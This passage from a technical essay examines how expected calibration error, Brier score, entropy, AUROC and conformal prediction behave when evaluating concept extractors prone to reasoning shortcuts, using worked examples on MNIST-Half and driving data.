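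1 + (share of pairs of draws that match) − 2 · (share of draws that equal the true vector)

For the shortcut-aware model, this gives 1 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.50 on average. With 21 concepts, two draws would rarely match on all of them, so the score would be close to 1 for most models. Scoring two concepts at a time is more practical, because each of the 210 pairs in BDD-OIA has only four combinations of values.

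ECE does not extend easily to joint distributions. Binning only the confidence in the most likely vector does not help in the example. If the coin-flip model picks at random among its four tied vectors, it is right 25% of the time at 25% confidence, so it is again calibrated by this measure. A stricter test would group inputs by the entire predicted distribution, but the number of bins then grows exponentially with the number of classes, as Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana (2026) explain in *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks*. If we round each probability to the nearest 10%, there are 286 possible distributions over the four combinations of two yes-or-no concepts, and 19,448 over the eight combinations of three.

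Label accuracy is the easiest check because it needs no concept labels. Label ECE is less reliable. If the test set also contained equal numbers of (0, 0) and (1, 1), the coin-flip model would give the label 1 a probability of 50% on every input, and that label would be correct for half of them. The model would then predict the base rate for labels too, so its label ECE would be zero.

### Awareness of ambiguity can score badly

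On MNIST-Half, three mappings fit the training sums: the correct one and the two shortcuts derived earlier. A fully shortcut-aware model should assign them equal probability. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) likewise defines the target for shortcut awareness as a uniform distribution over the concept values that are indistinguishable given the data.

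Suppose a model assigns 34% probability to one of three mappings and 33% to each of the others. All three read the digits 0 and 1 correctly, so the model is certain about those. For an image of a 2, 3 or 4, the three mappings give three different values, so the model gives the 34% mapping's value with 34% confidence. Its accuracy on these digits depends entirely on which mapping has the 34%.

| Mapping slightly ahead | Accuracy on 2, 3 and 4 | ECE on 2, 3 and 4 | ECE on all test digits |
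|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 66 points | 38 points |
| Either shortcut | 0% | 34 points | 19 points |

The model that reads every digit correctly gets the worse score because it is underconfident. The unconditional version of the diffusion model in the experiments by van Krieken and colleagues may be a partial example, since its high ECE on MNIST-Half seems to come partly from underconfidence.

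These figures assume exact marginals. With 1,000 draws, sampling noise often hides a lead of one percentage point, so the leading value gets the highest estimate for only about half of the images. This random tie-breaking would lower the ECE on the ambiguous digits to roughly 15 points if the correct mapping leads and 10 if a shortcut does. More draws would raise it towards 66 and 34 points respectively.

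The Brier score changes much less. Summed over the five possible digits, it is 0.65 on the ambiguous digits if the correct mapping is the most probable and 0.67 if a shortcut is. A model that is certain of a shortcut scores 2.

An evaluator can keep ECE by binning the probabilities of all values, pooled across the digits, instead of only the probability of the predicted value. Each ambiguous image then contributes three probabilities of about 33%, and one of the three values is true, so the gap is close to zero whichever mapping has the highest probability. But a model that gave 20% to each of the five digits on every image would also have a gap of zero, so this version of ECE needs to be reported with label accuracy.

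Hedging does give a better ECE on average over repeated training runs. If training ended in certainty about each of the three mappings equally often, the ECE on the ambiguous digits would be 0 points for the correct mapping and 100 for each of the other two, an average of 67. For the nearly even model, with each mapping ahead equally often, the average is 45. A single run can easily reverse that order, because a model that happens to be certain of the correct mapping scores a perfect zero even though nothing in its training data justified that certainty.

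Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf propose producing the even split directly, by listing the relabellings that leave the program's output unchanged and averaging the model's distribution over them. In the two-digit task, the only such relabellings are leaving the digits alone and swapping them. A model that is certain of (1, 0) therefore ends up giving (0, 1) and (1, 0) 50% each, without further training, and its label probabilities stay the same. They report that this method is better calibrated on MNIST shortcut tasks than an ensemble trained to disagree.

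The exact version of the method requires relabellings that can be undone, such as the swap. The 3-2-3 shortcut can't be undone because it maps both 2 and 4 to 3. Where the method applies, it creates exact ties between probabilities, so ECE depends on how the code breaks them. If the code always picks the lower digit and 80% of the test digits are 0s, a model that gives 50% to each of the two digits is right 80% of the time and has an ECE of 30 points.

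### Groups and changed conditions

A driving model might assign 80% confidence to every pedestrian prediction, and be right 90% of the time by day and 60% at night. If two thirds of the test images are from daytime, the overall accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero, but the model is still overconfident by 20 percentage points at night.

The multicalibration error that Dai and colleagues use covers every group on a chosen list, but it multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of all cases. A third of the images were taken at night, so the 20-point night-time gap counts as 6.7 points. If only 5% were taken at night, the same gap would count as one point. For a safety check, the unweighted gap is more useful, together with the number of cases in the group. In a test set of 4,500 images, 5% is 225, enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% with a standard error of 2.7 points.

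Grouping images by the concept under test makes even a calibrated model look miscalibrated. When such a model is 90% confident that an image contains a red light, it is wrong one time in ten. Among the images without a red light, all of those predictions are wrong. Grouping by time of day, weather or camera type avoids this problem.

Recalibration can hide errors on particular groups of inputs. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, explain that a classifier calibrated on average is often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones. Temperature scaling cannot correct both errors because it makes all predictions more confident or all less confident. Their method for ensembles, also called JUCAL, fits one number for the confidence of each member and another for how strongly the members disagree. In tests on text classification, it reduced log loss by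 up to 15% compared with existing methods.

A marginal of 50% can mean that every member is unsure because the image is smudged, or that the members are certain of opposite readings because of a shortcut. ECE does not distinguish between these cases, but the difference matters because concept labels can help only in the second.

ECE can change when conditions change, even if the model behaves the same within each group. If the driving model moves to a fleet that drives half its time at night, its accuracy falls to 75% and its ECE rises from 0 to 5 points. In a fleet that drives only at night, its ECE would be 20 points. An evaluator who has measured the groups separately can predict these numbers, but can't do the same for conditions missing from the test set, such as snow.

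New combinations of familiar concepts can ruin calibration. In the BEARS experiments on MNIST-Half, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog's label ECE rose from 2 points on the pairs used in training to 92 points on other pairs of the same digits. For example, a model with the 3-2-3 shortcut reads 3 + 3 as 2 + 2 and answers 4 instead of 6, as confidently as it gives correct sums on the training pairs. With BEARS, the label ECE on new pairs was 39 points, much lower but still large.

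### Missing and uncertain concept labels

Concept labels are expensive, but labels a user has already bought may not help measure ECE. If active learning chose the most uncertain images for labelling, an ECE computed on them applies only to those images, so the evaluation needs a separate random sample.

Users without concept labels can still check whether a task allows shortcuts. In their introduction to reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues describe *countrss*, a program that translates the conditions for a shortcut into a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions to that formula. It needs the rules and the combinations of concepts in the training data, but no trained model. It also assumes that the extractor processes each object separately.

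Another option is to train several extractors and see whether they agree. If they all predict the correct labels but disagree about the concepts, the task has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none. In the two-digit task, if each of five extractors were independently and equally likely to learn the correct or the swapped reading, all five would agree one time in 16. Networks with the same design may well tend to learn the same shortcut, which would make agreement more common.

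Large pretrained models can label concepts cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that they sometimes get even basic concepts wrong. The effect on ECE depends on the confidence. If a fraction e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a model with accuracy a appears to have an accuracy of

a + e(1 − 2a)

With 5% wrong labels, a model that is right 99% of the time at 99% confidence appears to be right only 94.1% of the time, so its ECE is 4.9 points instead of zero. At 50% confidence, the wrong labels have no effect on average. If people check a random sample of labels to estimate the error rate, the evaluator can use it to calculate the model's true accuracy from its measured accuracy. This correction fails when the label errors are not random. If the labelling model and the concept extractor both miss distant pedestrians, the extractor will look better calibrated than it is.

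Some concepts have no clear true value. Suppose seven out of ten annotators see a pedestrian in each of 100 blurry images, and a model gives each image a 70% chance of showing one. If the evaluator uses the majority vote as the label, all 100 images count as showing a pedestrian, and the model's ECE is 30 points even though its probability equals the share of annotators who saw a pedestrian.

*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) replaces the share of positive labels in each bin with the average of the annotators' probabilities. That average is 70% here, so the SMECE is zero. Leznik also proves that more data does not correct ordinary ECE when the labels come from a threshold, as in a majority vote. In a simulation, a model that gave the exact probabilities had an ECE of 11.5 points with both 500 and 10,000 cases.

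Ordinary ECE can work when the target is a probability, although Leznik argues that it is always the wrong measure in such cases. If the evaluator uses the label of one randomly chosen annotator for each image, about 70 of the 100 labels will be positive, and ECE approaches zero as the number of images grows. SMECE removes the noise of that random choice, but it treats the annotators' probabilities as the truth. If a radiologist's 70% judgements are right only half the time, a model that copies them has a SMECE of zero but is 20 points overconfident.

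### Why ECE is still worth reporting

ECE is in percentage points and is easier to interpret directly than a Brier score such as 0.074. The difference between average confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE. So if the ECE is 3 points on 1,000 test predictions, a user who adds up the stated chances of error will predict the number of mistakes to within 30.

The Brier score can also be better for a model whose confidence is misleading. Suppose one model is 99% confident in every prediction and right 95% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.049 and 0.090, so the first model is better by this measure, and for many purposes it is. But it makes five times as many mistakes as its confidence implies. ECE shows this problem, since it is 4 percentage points for the first model and 0 for the second.

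The strongest argument for computing ECE on concepts is that it revealed DeepProbLog's confident shortcuts on MNIST-Half, which the label ECE on the training pairs did not. The label ECE on new pairs also revealed them, but someone with concept labels could have detected them without testing new pairs.

Computing ECE takes little extra work once the concept labels exist. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it needs only a confidence and a judgement of correctness for each case. They recommend reporting a calibration score with the main performance score of every benchmark, which for concepts would mean reporting ECE with concept accuracy or F1.

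### Entropy, ranking and prediction sets

Per-concept entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over a concept's values, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over those values. It requires no labels. On MNIST-Half, a model that splits its probability evenly over the three mappings has an entropy of 1.58 bits for images of 2, 3 and 4, and zero for images of 0 and 1. A model that is certain of a shortcut has zero entropy for every image.

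A model that gives each of the five digits 20% has an entropy of 2.32 bits on every image, so high entropy alone is not a merit. If the user can list the possible mappings, it is more useful to compare the model's entropy with the entropy those mappings imply. Entropy estimated from samples is slightly too low. For three equally likely values, the error is about 0.18 bits with eight draws and negligible with 1,000.

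With concept labels, an evaluator can also test whether confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The nearly even MNIST-Half model with a shortcut ahead has a confidence of 100% when it is right and 34% when it is wrong, so its AUROC is 100%, even though its ECE is 19 points. A model that is certain of the shortcut has an AUROC of 50%, no better than chance. AUROC cannot replace ECE because it depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged.

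Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible values. In the simplest version, the user chooses a threshold so that the model gives the true value at least that probability in at least 90% of a labelled sample, with a small adjustment for the sample size. For a new image, the set contains every value whose probability reaches the threshold. If the new images come from the same source as the sample, the set contains the true value at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model is badly calibrated.

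A poor model produces larger sets. When the nearly even MNIST-Half model slightly favors a shortcut, it gives the true value of every ambiguous digit a probability of 33%, so the threshold is 33%. An image of a 0 gets the set {0}, and an image of a 2 gets {2, 3, 4}, so the user can see exactly which values are unresolved. A model that is certain of a shortcut gives the true value a probability of zero on more than half of the digits, so its threshold is zero and every set contains all five digits. The constant pedestrian model always returns both "present" and "absent".

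Heiss and colleagues use set size in this way and report sets up to 20% smaller with JUCAL at the same coverage. Like ECE, the conformal guarantee holds only on average. If 10% of the images are taken at night, the sets could miss the true value for every night image and still reach 90% coverage overall.
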